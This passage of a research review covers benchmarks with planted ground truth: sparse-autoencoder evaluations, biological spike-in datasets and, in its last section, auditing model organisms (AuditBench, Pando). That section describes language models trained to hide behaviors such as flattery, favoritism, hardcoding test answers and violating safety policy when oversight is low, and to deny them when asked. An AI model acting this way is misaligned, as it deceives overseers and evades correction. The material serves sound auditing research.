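5. **Sum.** The activation is *a* = Σ *c*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + *b*, where *b* is a constant offset. About 34 features contribute to a typical activation.

Two scores measure how well an SAE recovers the true features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average cosine similarity between latents and true features under the best one-to-one matching. The F1 score measures how well each latent detects the true feature closest to it, combining precision and recall into one number. A latent that points in the right direction but fires too often can have a high MCC and a low F1.

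Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents each. This was fewer than the number of true features, as is probably also the case for SAEs trained on real models. Matryoshka SAEs, in which nested subsets of the latents must each reconstruct the activation, did best, with F1 peaking at about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect those features.

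Matching-pursuit SAEs, which pick their latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations most accurately but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs got better at reconstructing activations and worse at recovering features. On a real model, where nobody can check the features, the better reconstruction would have looked like an improvement in the SAE.

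Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs, not the linear representation hypothesis. The experiment shows that SAEs have faults that would remain even if the hypothesis were true, but it can't show that the hypothesis is true of real networks, because the simulator has it built in.

### How the simulator favors sparse autoencoders

An SAE rebuilds an activation as *â* = Σ *f*ⱼ*w*ⱼ + *b*′, where *f*ⱼ is the strength of latent *j* and *w*ⱼ is its direction. The simulator uses the same formula with different letters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this and call their benchmark a "best-case scenario" for SAEs. On this benchmark, a tool built to find features of another shape would gain nothing from its extra flexibility and might do worse.

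Simulated data can match a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) settings as well as its formula. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which nobody could do for a real model because the true numbers are unknown. When every feature fired equally often, a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents per input, recovered 99.9% of the features. When the firing rates varied widely, as they seem to in real models, it recovered 43%.

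A developer who had run only the first test could have reported an almost perfect tool. Some of the drop has a simpler cause. The rarest features in the second test fired about three times per million activations, so any method would struggle to learn them. Matching assumptions were also not enough for success, since three other kinds of SAE had the same advantages and failed even when all features fired equally often. One of them closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features, although it explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. The setting was also harsh, because directions overlap more in 100 dimensions than in the thousands a language model has.

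These results show that the simulator's settings matter, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has, how strongly those features correlate or how deep their hierarchies go.

### An audit of SAEBench

For real models, researchers have to judge SAEs by indirect measures. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues assembled a suite of these measures in *SAEBench* (2025), which became the standard. Chanin audited six of its evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026).

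Chanin set out five requirements for a good metric. It should track true quality wherever that is known, and its score should improve as an SAE trains. It should give the same score when rerun on the same SAE with a different random seed. Scores for different SAEs should differ by much more than the metric's noise, and the metric should rank SAEs the same way under settings that are supposed to be interchangeable.

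The spurious correlation removal (SCR) metric starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, so the probe may rely on gender to recognize a profession. The evaluator switches off the *N* latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. For the targeted probe perturbation (TPP) metric, the evaluator switches off the *N* latents that matter most to a probe for one profession and measures how much more this lowers that probe's accuracy than the accuracy of probes for other professions.

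No single set of SAEs could test all five requirements, so Chanin used three. Chanin first measured noise by running each evaluation five times on one published SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
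| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, *N* = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, *N* = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, *N* = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, *N* = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

Sparse probing measures how well a few latents predict a label, and sae-probes does the same on 113 datasets instead of 5. Autointerp measures how well text descriptions of latents predict when the latents fire. RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others. The last column is 3.93 times the standard deviation. Two single-run scores must differ by that much to count as different with 95% confidence. For TPP at *N* = 50, that gap is almost as large as the score.

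The second test tracked SAEs through training, again on Gemma-2-2B. Chanin first trained four deliberately different SAEs. At *N* = 500, both SCR and TPP fell during training. At *N* = 10, the usual setting, TPP rose slightly, but SCR still fell for two of the four.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) contains a similar case. In one of its training setups, SCR at *N* = 20 was 0.229 for an SAE trained on the smallest amount of data and −0.061 for one trained on a hundred times as much, although the second SAE was better at preserving the language model's performance. The falling score makes SCR a poor measure of overall quality, but it doesn't prove that the metric is broken, because longer training might harm the property that SCR measures.

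Chanin then trained four SAEs that differed only in one setting, each from three random seeds. This is closer to what developers do when they test a small improvement. Only 7 of 34 scores separated the four variants with any confidence. On several of the others, including SCR at *N* = 10, a different variant scored best with each seed.

Four of the seven successful scores measure how well the SAE rebuilds activations or preserves the model's output. The other three are two versions of sae-probes and one RAVEL score. The simulated experiments had shown that an SAE can rebuild activations well while finding few of the features, so the first four scores, though among the best at separating similar SAEs, may be separating them on the wrong quality.

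### Checking the metrics on simulated features

A metric can give consistent results and distinguish between SAEs but still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs of known quality on SynthSAEBench. Sparse probing on individual features tracked MCC fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.76, depending on the number of latents. The correlation for TPP at *N* = 10 was −0.03. For SCR, it was 0.65 at *N* = 10 and −0.64 at *N* = 500. Even at *N* = 10, SCR ranked an artificial SAE built with perfect knowledge of the features below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

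The simulator limits what we can conclude from these numbers. "Quality" here means recovering straight directions that the simulator put there, so the test can't reveal a metric that fails when real features have another shape. The test also excludes Autointerp and RAVEL, because they need real language and the simulated features have no meaning. The correlations also depend on the simulator's settings. SCR's correlation at *N* = 10 was 0.90 when Chanin made feature strengths vary more, and −0.10 when features fired 1.5 times as often. Each figure comes from only five trained SAEs, so both are rough, and nobody knows which setting is closest to a real model.

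The evidence against SCR and TPP is stronger than the evidence for sparse probing, because SCR and TPP also had problems on a real language model, while the evidence that sparse probing tracks true quality comes only from the simulator.

Sparse probing also fails to detect when an SAE assigns the wrong directions to its latents. Chanin found this on the real model by shuffling those directions. The SAE's scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp hardly changed, because these metrics depend only on when latents fire. Its scores on SCR, TPP and RAVEL dropped sharply. A researcher who follows Chanin's advice to avoid SCR and TPP should keep RAVEL or another test that uses the directions.

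### Percolation data

SynthSAEBench specifies what activations look like. An approach that assumes less is to simulate only the data, train a network on them and see what activations it develops. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026) did this in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, using a model from statistical physics to generate the data.

Percolation theory describes the clusters that form when someone fills points on a grid at random. At one critical density, the clusters have a power-law distribution of sizes and look similar at every scale. In high dimensions, the theory also determines the exponents, so researchers don't have to choose them. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson consider these clusters a better imitation of natural data, in which categories contain subcategories and a few categories are far more common than the rest.

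They build each cluster by merging. Every data point starts as a group of its own, and groups then join two at a time until the cluster is complete. Each group along the way has a hidden variable *z*, drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. The network has to predict a number for each point from its position, and that number combines the hidden variables of all the groups to which the point belongs:

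*y* = (*z*₀ + *z*₁ + … + *z*_d) / √(1 + *d*).

Here *z*₀ belongs to the whole cluster and *z*_d to a single point. The trained networks explained 94% of the variance in *y* on a single large cluster and 88% on a dataset of many clusters, compared with 51% and 39% for linear regression on the positions. Linear probes predicted the hidden variables better from the networks' activations than from the raw positions. Nobody had built linear features into these activations, so the probe results are some evidence that training can produce them.

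It is limited evidence, because *y* is a linear sum of the hidden variables, which makes a linear representation a natural solution. The network may not use the hidden variables at all. Copying the answer of the nearest known point explained 94% and 86% of the variance, about as much as the network did, so the network might have learned something like a lookup table.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the factors that generated the data from those that the model uses for its predictions. An interpretability tool should find the factors that the model uses, but percolation data provide exact ground truth only for the factors that generated the data. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson acknowledge that testing specific hypotheses about the network will require interventions. They did not test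 any SAEs, and they leave open whether their data would reproduce the faults that SAEs show on language models.

### Do real networks store sparse linear features?

The success of probes and steering vectors partly supports the assumption. Both use single directions and often work on real language models, so these models store at least some information linearly, but this doesn't show that they store all of it that way.

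Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer indirect support. Their simulated activations reproduce several patterns that researchers had seen in language-model SAEs, such as the stronger performance of Matryoshka SAEs and the gap between SAEs and probes. But other kinds of data might produce the same patterns. For example, probes, unlike SAEs, learn from labels, so one would expect them to outperform SAEs on many kinds of data.

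There is also evidence against the simple form of the assumption. Engels and colleagues found features in language models that are not single directions, including some that appear to be circular. Gupta and colleagues cite this work, as do Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. Others have proposed that features lie along curved surfaces, or that attention produces shapes with flat sides and corners.

Suppose a model places the days of the week around a circle and moves along it to work out which day comes three days after Tuesday. An SAE could give each day its own latent. It would rebuild the activations perfectly, and every latent would have a clear label, but the latents would leave out the circular order that the model uses to calculate. SynthSAEBench can't penalize this mistake because it contains no circles. If a model represented an objective in a similar form, a high score on the benchmark would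 be no reason to expect an SAE to find that objective.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest building simulators on several rival hypotheses and checking which one makes SAEs behave as they do on real models. This would test the assumption as well as the tools. They warn that scoring SAEs on curved features is difficult. Their MCC metric, for example, pairs each latent with one true direction, but a circular feature has no single direction.

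## Known signals added to real biological data

A simulator has to imitate both the signal and the rest of the data. With semi-synthetic data, biologists control only the signal and take the rest from real data, or at least from a real measuring instrument.

Simulated backgrounds are often unrealistic. In *ReSeq simulates realistic Illumina high-throughput sequencing data*, Schmeing and Robinson (2021) compared four programs that simulate reads, the short stretches of DNA sequence that a sequencing machine produces. All four poorly reproduced how often short combinations of letters occur in real reads. Schmeing and Robinson, who were introducing their own simulator, say that tools tested on simulated reads score almost perfectly as a result.

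Adding known signals to real data has its own difficulty, because someone still has to create and insert the signal. Biologists have done this with RNA molecules, mutations and short DNA patterns.

### Molecules of known amount: the golden spike experiment

A microarray is a chip covered with short DNA probes. RNA from a sample carries a fluorescent label and sticks to the probes that match it, so a brighter spot means more RNA. Some RNA also sticks to probes that don't match. An analysis program has to correct for this, combine the readings from each gene's probes into one number, and put the chips on a common scale (normalization). By 2005, biologists could choose among dozens of methods for doing this, and two methods could produce lists of genes whose activity had changed that overlapped by as little as 60–70%.

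A spike-in experiment tests these methods by adding known amounts of RNA to a sample. The chip maker Affymetrix had added 42 RNAs to biological samples, and the company Gene Logic had added 11. But the added RNAs were few, and nobody knew the amounts of the other RNAs in the samples, which made false positives hard to count.

Choe, Boutros and colleagues (2005), in *Preferred analysis methods for Affymetrix GeneChips*, therefore replaced the biological sample as well. They made 3,860 fruit-fly RNAs and mixed them into two samples. In the "spike" sample, 1,309 of the RNAs were between 1.2 and 4 times as abundant as in the control, and the other 2,551 were equally abundant in both. They ran each sample on three chips. Only the chips and their chemistry were real, but these produce much of the noise the programs have to handle. The result became known as the golden spike dataset.

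Choe and colleagues tried about 150 combinations of processing steps. The best combination found 71% of the changed RNAs when 10% of its reported changes were false. It found 93% of those that had at least doubled and none of those that had risen 1.2-fold. The programs also underestimated how many of their reported changes were false. When the estimated share was 5%, the actual share was 18%.

Statisticians soon objected that the experiment itself had distorted these results. Irizarry, Cope and Wu (2006), in *Feature-level exploration of a published Affymetrix GeneChip control dataset*, pointed out that the added RNAs were unusually bright. On their logarithmic scale, fewer than 10% of genes in a typical experiment exceed an intensity of 10, but more than 80% of the added RNAs did. About 10% of the genes on the chip changed, and all of these increased.

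That one-sidedness matters because many normalization methods assume that few genes change, or that increases and decreases roughly balance. Suppose a sample contains ten RNAs that each give a signal of 100, and an experimenter doubles the amount of three of them. The total signal rises from 1,000 to 1,300. A program that assumes a constant total divides every signal by 1.3, so the seven unchanged RNAs seem to fall to 77.

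Irizarry and colleagues also found an artifact in the raw data. RNAs that Choe and colleagues had added to both samples in equal amounts looked less abundant in the spike sample than in the control, and formed a cluster separate from the probes with no matching RNA. Irizarry and colleagues plotted 100 random pairs of chips from a public archive in the same way, and none had such a cluster.

*A reanalysis of a published Affymetrix GeneChip control dataset* (Dabney and Storey, 2006) found a related problem in the statistics. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has really changed. For unchanged genes, p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, but in the golden spike data they were far too small. Dabney and Storey attributed this to the use of one mixture for all three chips in each group. Any accidental difference between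 the two mixtures would appear on every chip and look like a real change, just as measuring one person three times would not show how people vary.

Choe and colleagues replied that this couldn't be the cause. They had pooled all the unchanged RNAs before dividing them between the samples, so a pipetting error would have shifted them all by the same ratio, and by less than 0.3%. Gaile and Miecznikowski, in *Putative null distributions corresponding to tests of differential expression* (2007), instead traced the problem to the processing steps, which had left biases that varied with brightness. They had supplied analyses for Choe and colleagues' reply, so they weren't neutral, but they agreed with the critics that nobody should use the dataset to judge methods for estimating false discoveries.

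Meanwhile, other researchers were using the data to rank analysis methods and getting contradictory results. Pearson (2008), in *A comprehensive re-analysis of the Golden Spike data*, showed that the rankings depended on six choices, including which genes counted as unchanged. Most studies had included in the unchanged group more than 10,000 probe sets whose RNA was in neither sample. Those probes were dim and the added RNAs were bright, so a program could have separated the two groups well from brightness alone, without measuring any change.

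In one comparison, Pearson found that the DFW method, which seemed best at finding the RNAs that had risen 1.2-fold, was mostly reporting them as decreases. The artifact had made these RNAs look less abundant in the spike sample, and the scoring gave credit for a change in either direction. When Pearson counted only the equally abundant RNAs as unchanged, most of DFW's advantage disappeared. Pearson still considered the dataset useful, but more for identifying poor methods than for choosing the best one.

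### A balanced repeat

Choe and colleagues had a good answer to the complaint about balance. Increases and decreases may well not balance when someone compares two tissues or studies an immune response, and biologists can rarely check whether they do in a real experiment. Methods that assume balance will naturally do well on data that people assume to be balanced.

Members of the same laboratory later tested how much this mattered. Zhu, Miecznikowski and Halfon (2010), in *Preferred analysis methods for Affymetrix GeneChips. II*, built a second dataset, the platinum spike, in which some RNAs rose and others fell. They also adjusted the amounts of RNA so the chips were about as bright as those in the public archive.

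| | Golden spike | Platinum spike |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 6 | 18 |
| RNAs with changed abundance | 1,309 up | 1,146 up, 947 down |
| RNAs with equal abundance | 2,551 | 3,643 |
| Brightness | Higher than usual | Within the usual range |
| Combinations of methods that did well | Few | Most |
| Effect of normalizing all chips together | Harmful | Helpful |

The best methods for one dataset were not the best for the other, even among those that Choe and colleagues had tried. Zhu and colleagues concluded that there may be no single best method for all microarray experiments. To choose one, a biologist would need to know how balanced the changes in a real sample are, and biologists usually don't know this.

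The p-values for unchanged genes were also uneven in the platinum data, even though Zhu and colleagues had prepared three separate samples for each condition. This counts against Dabney and Storey's explanation, but not decisively, because Zhu and colleagues again treated repeat chips of one sample as independent. They judged the effect of doing so negligible.

Spike-ins can show how sensitive a method is to a change of known size in an RNA of known brightness, but not how many real biological changes are like that. Balance explains why normalization had opposite effects on the two datasets, but the datasets also differed in several other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of balance.

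### Mutations written into real reads

To find somatic mutations, which arise in a person's cells during life, cancer researchers sequence a tumor and normal tissue from the same patient. A program called a mutation caller then searches for DNA letters that differ between the two. Results vary widely between callers. When four major genome centers analyzed the same lung cancer samples, only 31% of the 5,380 single-letter mutations they reported were on all four lists.

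Nobody has a complete list of any tumor's true mutations. A benchmark can instead mix reads from two people whose genomes are well known and treat the differences between them as mutations. But this method can add only differences that somebody has already found, so they are known to be findable.

BAMSurgeon, a program released in 2015, edits the reads directly.

1. It starts with deep sequencing data from a single cell line and divides the reads at random into two halves. One half serves as the normal tissue and the other becomes the tumor.
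2. It picks positions in the tumor half and changes the letter in some of the reads that cover each one. To plant a mutation in half of the DNA at a position with 30 reads, it edits 15 of them.
3. It matches the edited reads to the reference genome again, since a changed letter can affect where a read seems to belong, and puts them back among the others.

Because the mutations are added to real sequencing data, the machine's errors and uneven coverage are real. The developers planted the same mutations while varying the random split, the alignment program and the cell line, and ran four mutation callers on each version. The same two callers took the top two places every time.

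The ICGC-TCGA DREAM Somatic Mutation Calling Challenge used BAMSurgeon to make three simulated tumors of increasing difficulty. The first had 3,537 planted mutations, and the third had 7,903, some of them in only a fifth of the DNA to imitate a tumor with several populations of cells. Over 157 days, 21 teams submitted 248 sets of predictions.

On the easiest tumor, recall ranged from 56% to 99% and precision from 10% to nearly 100%. Much of the difference came from the programs' settings rather than their algorithms. The median team raised its F1 score from 0.64 to 0.91 as it saw its results on a public leaderboard. Scores were almost identical on a part of the genome that the organizers had kept off the leaderboard, so the teams had not merely tuned their programs to the visible answers. A majority vote among the submissions matched the best team on the first tumor and beat it on the other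 two.

The false positives followed patterns. In all three tumors, they included too many changes from C to T where the next letter was G. Real human cancers have a very similar pattern, which researchers associate with aging. The planted mutations did not, so a researcher who trusted the callers' output could have found signs of aging that the organizers had not planted. Another common error was a C replaced by a letter that made a run of three, such as ACA read as AAA.

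The organizers suggested that the first pattern might come from chemical damage during DNA preparation, or from real mutations present at low levels in the cells. If the second explanation is right, some of the mutations counted as false positives were real. Using a real background has this drawback because the answer key lists only what the organizers planted, and nobody knows everything that was already there.

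BAMSurgeon also makes its tumors slightly easier than real ones. It skips a position if too few reads cover it or if too many of the edited reads fail to align. For the first tumor, it planted 3,537 of the 4,000 mutations the organizers requested. The skipped positions were probably among those where a natural mutation would also be hard to find. The program also chose positions at random, so a caller would gain nothing from using information about where cancers tend to mutate.

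The challenge therefore tests how well a caller detects a single changed letter at a given frequency amid real sequencing noise, but not how closely the planted mutations resemble a tumor's own. According to *Valection*, a paper on choosing which predicted mutations to verify, the challenge also had a second part that used real tumors and experimentally verified results.

### Sequence patterns in realistic DNA

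The third design tests explanation methods like those Zhou and colleagues compared. These methods score how much each letter of a DNA sequence contributed to a neural network's prediction. Here the networks predict whether a stretch of DNA is active in a given cell type. A good method should highlight the motifs, the short patterns that transcription factors bind to.

Earlier tests generated random DNA and inserted motifs at random places. In real DNA, transcription factors often bind together, and the motifs of activating factors tend to lie near the middle of an active region. Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, kept these arrangements by starting from real 400-letter sequences.

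They first ran a program that finds motifs more common in active regions than in inactive ones, and recorded where each motif occurred in both groups. They then shuffled each active sequence while preserving how often each pair of neighboring letters occurs, and put the motifs back in their original places. The shuffling was meant to destroy any motif that the search had missed. For each inactive sequence, they used a shuffled active sequence as the background and inserted the inactive sequence's own motifs.

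The last step removed a shortcut. Active regions can differ from inactive ones in their overall share of the letters G and C, and a network could learn this difference instead of the motifs. Because the backgrounds matched and both groups contained motifs, the network had to learn which combinations and positions of motifs matter.

Prakash and colleagues built datasets for five cell types and tested 19 versions of explanation methods. A method based on GradCAM, a technique from image recognition, had done well in an earlier test on simpler simulated DNA, but it did poorly here. GradCAM calculates one weight for each of a network layer's pattern detectors:

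α*ₖ* = (1/*L*) Σ*ᵢ* ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵢ*ᵏ*

Here *y* is the network's output, *A*ᵢ*ᵏ* is the activity of detector *k* at position *i*, and *L* is the number of positions. The weight is an average over the whole sequence, so a detector that matters only in one place, perhaps because another motif is nearby, gets the same weight everywhere. Prakash and colleagues found that multiplying each activity by its own gradient, without averaging, worked better, which suggests that the averaging caused the problem. Taking account of position would matter less in random DNA with independently placed motifs.

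Integrated Gradients, another popular method, sometimes did worse than simply multiplying each input by its gradient. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a straight line between a reference sequence and the real one. The points in between are blends of letters that don't correspond to any DNA, and the networks' outputs could vary erratically there.

This design keeps the real motifs in their original positions and scrambles the DNA between them. The test can show whether an explanation method finds the kinds of motifs that the search program recognizes, but not whether it would find regulatory patterns that the program missed, because the shuffling removed those patterns.

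As with the percolation data, the answer key describes the data, not what the network uses. The networks had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.85, so they may not have used some of the motifs. If so, an explanation method that correctly gave those motifs low scores would lose points.

### Three checks on a planted signal

These cases suggest three checks for anyone who plants a signal, including researchers who train a hidden behavior into a language model.

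A ranking of tools deserves more trust if it holds when the signal is added in a different way. BAMSurgeon's ranking of four callers held, at least under the changes that its developers tried, but the ranking from the golden spike did not hold in the platinum spike. Meng and Chen (2018) varied the data further in *A database of simulated tumor genomes*, using BAMSurgeon to make 135 tumors that differ in number of cell populations, mutation frequency and read quality. All 135 depend on BAMSurgeon's way of editing reads, so they can't reveal a fault in that editing.

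**Planted signals should match the strength of natural ones.** Zhu and colleagues did this by comparing brightness with archived experiments and by adding 24 RNAs at known concentrations, equivalent to between a few and a few hundred copies per cell. But the only natural cases available for comparison are those already detected, which are probably stronger than average. It is safer to plant signals at several strengths, including some too weak for any tool to find, and to report the results for each strength separately. In Pearson's analysis, a single average would have hidden that the combination of methods with the best overall score did worse than another on RNAs that had at least doubled, and that this other combination did worse than many on smaller increases.

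**Experimenters can test whether the procedure for adding a signal is itself detectable**, because a tool may be finding traces of the procedure instead of the signal. One test is to carry out the procedure without adding a signal. In the golden spike experiment, some RNAs were added in equal amounts to both conditions, and their probes still looked different from probes with no matching RNA. The equivalent for BAMSurgeon would be to remove some reads, realign them and put them back unedited. Another test is to check whether a property that should be irrelevant can separate planted cases from the rest, as brightness could in the golden spike data. If either test finds a difference, the experimenter can give both groups the same treatment, as Prakash and colleagues did when they inserted motifs into shuffled backgrounds for both active and inactive sequences.

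## Language models trained to have a known hidden behavior

Interpretability researchers can plant a signal by training a model organism, a language model with a known hidden behavior. They then test whether a tool helps an investigator find the behavior without being told what it is. Ideally, the model is otherwise ordinary. But training can also cause changes that have little to do with the behavior, and a tool may be detecting those instead.

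### How researchers plant a behavior

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 model organisms. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in many conversations, while others need a particular context. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaves normally with everyone else, and another subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions.

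Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behavior into models in two ways. Transcript distillation trains the model on 6,000 example conversations, half of which show the behavior. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behavior. The model picks up the behavior even though these documents only describe it.

Other researchers use preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one with the behavior and one without. A common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the response with the behavior more probable relative to the other.

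Newly trained model organisms often reveal their hidden behavior when asked, which would make the test too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a program to elicit confessions, had another model rewrite each one into an answer that reveals nothing, and trained the organisms on the rewritten answers. A second version, called KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and its models confessed less. Combining 14 behaviors, two ways of training them into a model, and two ways of suppressing confessions produced 56 models.

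Sheshadri and colleagues scored each tool by its uplift. The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target model and write the target's system prompt, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. The agent made 16 attempts at each target with each tool. In each attempt, after producing 25,000 tokens of its own, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behavior. The attempt counted as a success if a language model judged at least one guess correct, so the score doesn't show how often a tool led the agent to suspect something false.

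### What worked in AuditBench

With chat alone, the agent found the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The three most useful additions were all black-box tools:

- **Text completion** (58.0%) has the model continue raw text, without the usual chat format.
- **User sampling** (53.2%) has the model write the user's next message instead of its own.
- **Prefilling** (51.6%) forces the model to start its answer with chosen words.

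These scores are for "scaffolded" versions, in which a second model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, the same three techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. It helped much less on models trained on transcripts, and its advantage largely disappeared with KTO training. This is because a model that has learned from thousands of documents about PRISM-4 is likely to write more of them when given raw text to continue. Similarly, user sampling exposed the favoritism toward Anthropic researchers because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. Both tools recover training data, and a model that had developed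 a bad objective by itself might have no such data to reproduce.

White-box tools, which use a model's activations, helped mainly on the easiest targets. On document-trained models without KTO training, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the matching transcript-trained models they made almost no difference, and on KTO-trained models they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Activation oracles and one kind of steering did best, each beating chat on 8 of the 14 behaviors. The logit lens and SAEs helped little on any type of model. Steering the target toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent investigated them.

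SAEs did help in individual cases. One document-trained model criticizes proposed AI regulations. Using chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE added, it succeeded in 8, because features related to AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded prefilling.

The agent caused some of the failures. In two-thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never used it. One model cheats on programming tests by hardcoding the expected answers. The SAE returned features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A low score can therefore mean that the tool found nothing or that the agent made poor use of what the tool found.

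A tool's failure to find a planted behavior can also mean that the model barely shows it. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that all their Llama models showed the planted behavior more strongly than the original model. But *AuditBench* also includes versions made from a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only seven of 13 AuditBench models passed a stricter check against ordinary Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and at a rate at least 20 percentage points above the ordinary model's, after allowing for sampling error.

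### Pando: models that won't explain themselves

If a model would explain its hidden rule to anyone who asked, an investigator who finds the rule with an SAE hasn't shown that the SAE helped. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that controls for this by varying how well the models explain themselves.

In one study, 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B were trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Every input has ten labeled fields, and the rules are decision trees that use one to four of them. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and it might answer yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to give the true rule as their explanation, a third learned to give a false rule based on other fields, and a third learned only to answer yes or no.

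Zhong and colleagues express the problem as a bound. Let *D* be the examples an investigator has seen, *V* the model's own explanation, *W* the tool's output, and *Y* the model's decision on a new input *X*. The most that the tool can add to the best achievable accuracy is limited by

Acc(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ · *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)),

where *I* is the information that the tool's output carries about the decision beyond what the investigator already has. If *I* is 0.02 (in units based on natural logarithms), the tool can add at most 10 percentage points. If the explanation already reveals the rule, *I* is zero and even a perfect tool adds nothing.

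In the experiment, a language model saw ten inputs with the target's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool on the same inputs. It then wrote its best guess at the rule. A second language model used that guess to predict the target's decisions on 90 new inputs. The table shows how often the predictions were correct. The 90% confidence intervals are about two points either way.

| Information available | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
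|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Plus the model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plus gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Plus SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Plus logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Ten examples, decision-tree program | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

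When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked best. Otherwise, only the two gradient methods consistently helped, and the other tools did no better than the ten examples alone. The basic gradient method measures how much a small change in each part of the input shifts the model's preference for "yes" over "no", then adds up the results for each field. The other, relevance patching, refines this idea.

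To find out why, Zhong and colleagues calculated what explained the variation in each tool's importance scores for individual fields. Whether a field was part of the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in the relevance-patching scores, 19% for gradients and at most 2.3% for the other tools they analyzed. For the logit lens, 47% of the variation came from which field was being scored. The logit lens picked up what the model was reading about, which hardly depends on the rule.

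The last row of the table weakens the positive result. The decision-tree program had no access to the model's activations and used no language model. It searched for decision trees that fit the ten examples and took a majority vote among them. Its design assumed, correctly, that the rule was a tree, which gave it an advantage. Even so, it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching on models with false explanations. Better analysis of the same examples could therefore provide much of the accuracy that the gradient methods added. The gradient methods had a clearer lead at identifying which fields mattered. On models without explanations, relevance patching had an F1 score of 78% on this task, compared with 68% for the decision-tree program and 62% for the examples alone.

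Pando treats its negative results as more informative than its positive ones because its setting is so simple. Each field occupies its own words in the input, which makes it easy to add up gradients by field, and a real hidden objective is unlikely to depend on such neatly labeled inputs. But Pando used SAEs trained on the original Gemma model and didn't adapt them to the new rules, which is common practice and had practical reasons, including cost. It therefore tested existing SAEs rather than the best SAEs that someone could train for these models.

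### The dispute over budgets

Pando gave every method the same ten inputs, partly to avoid what it describes as an unequal comparison in AuditBench. It notes that AuditBench ran Petri, an automated black-box auditor, with a large budget, while the SAE tool only supplied results for a fixed set of 50 prompts.

Sheshadri and colleagues don't discuss the objection in the revised version of their paper, but their results are relevant to it. Agents that could read Petri's transcripts succeeded in only 30.9% of runs, less often than agents with chat alone, so Petri's budget didn't give it an advantage. The objection is stronger for the scaffolded tools, which could generate new prompts whenever the agent asked, guided by the agent's hints about what to look for. By contrast, the SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools read activations from the same 50 generic prompts regardless of what the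 agent suspected.

AuditBench is good evidence that the white-box tools it tested added little to ordinary chat. It is weaker evidence that black-box methods are better in principle, because it didn't include an SAE tool that could follow the agent's suspicions as those methods can.

### Traces of the training itself

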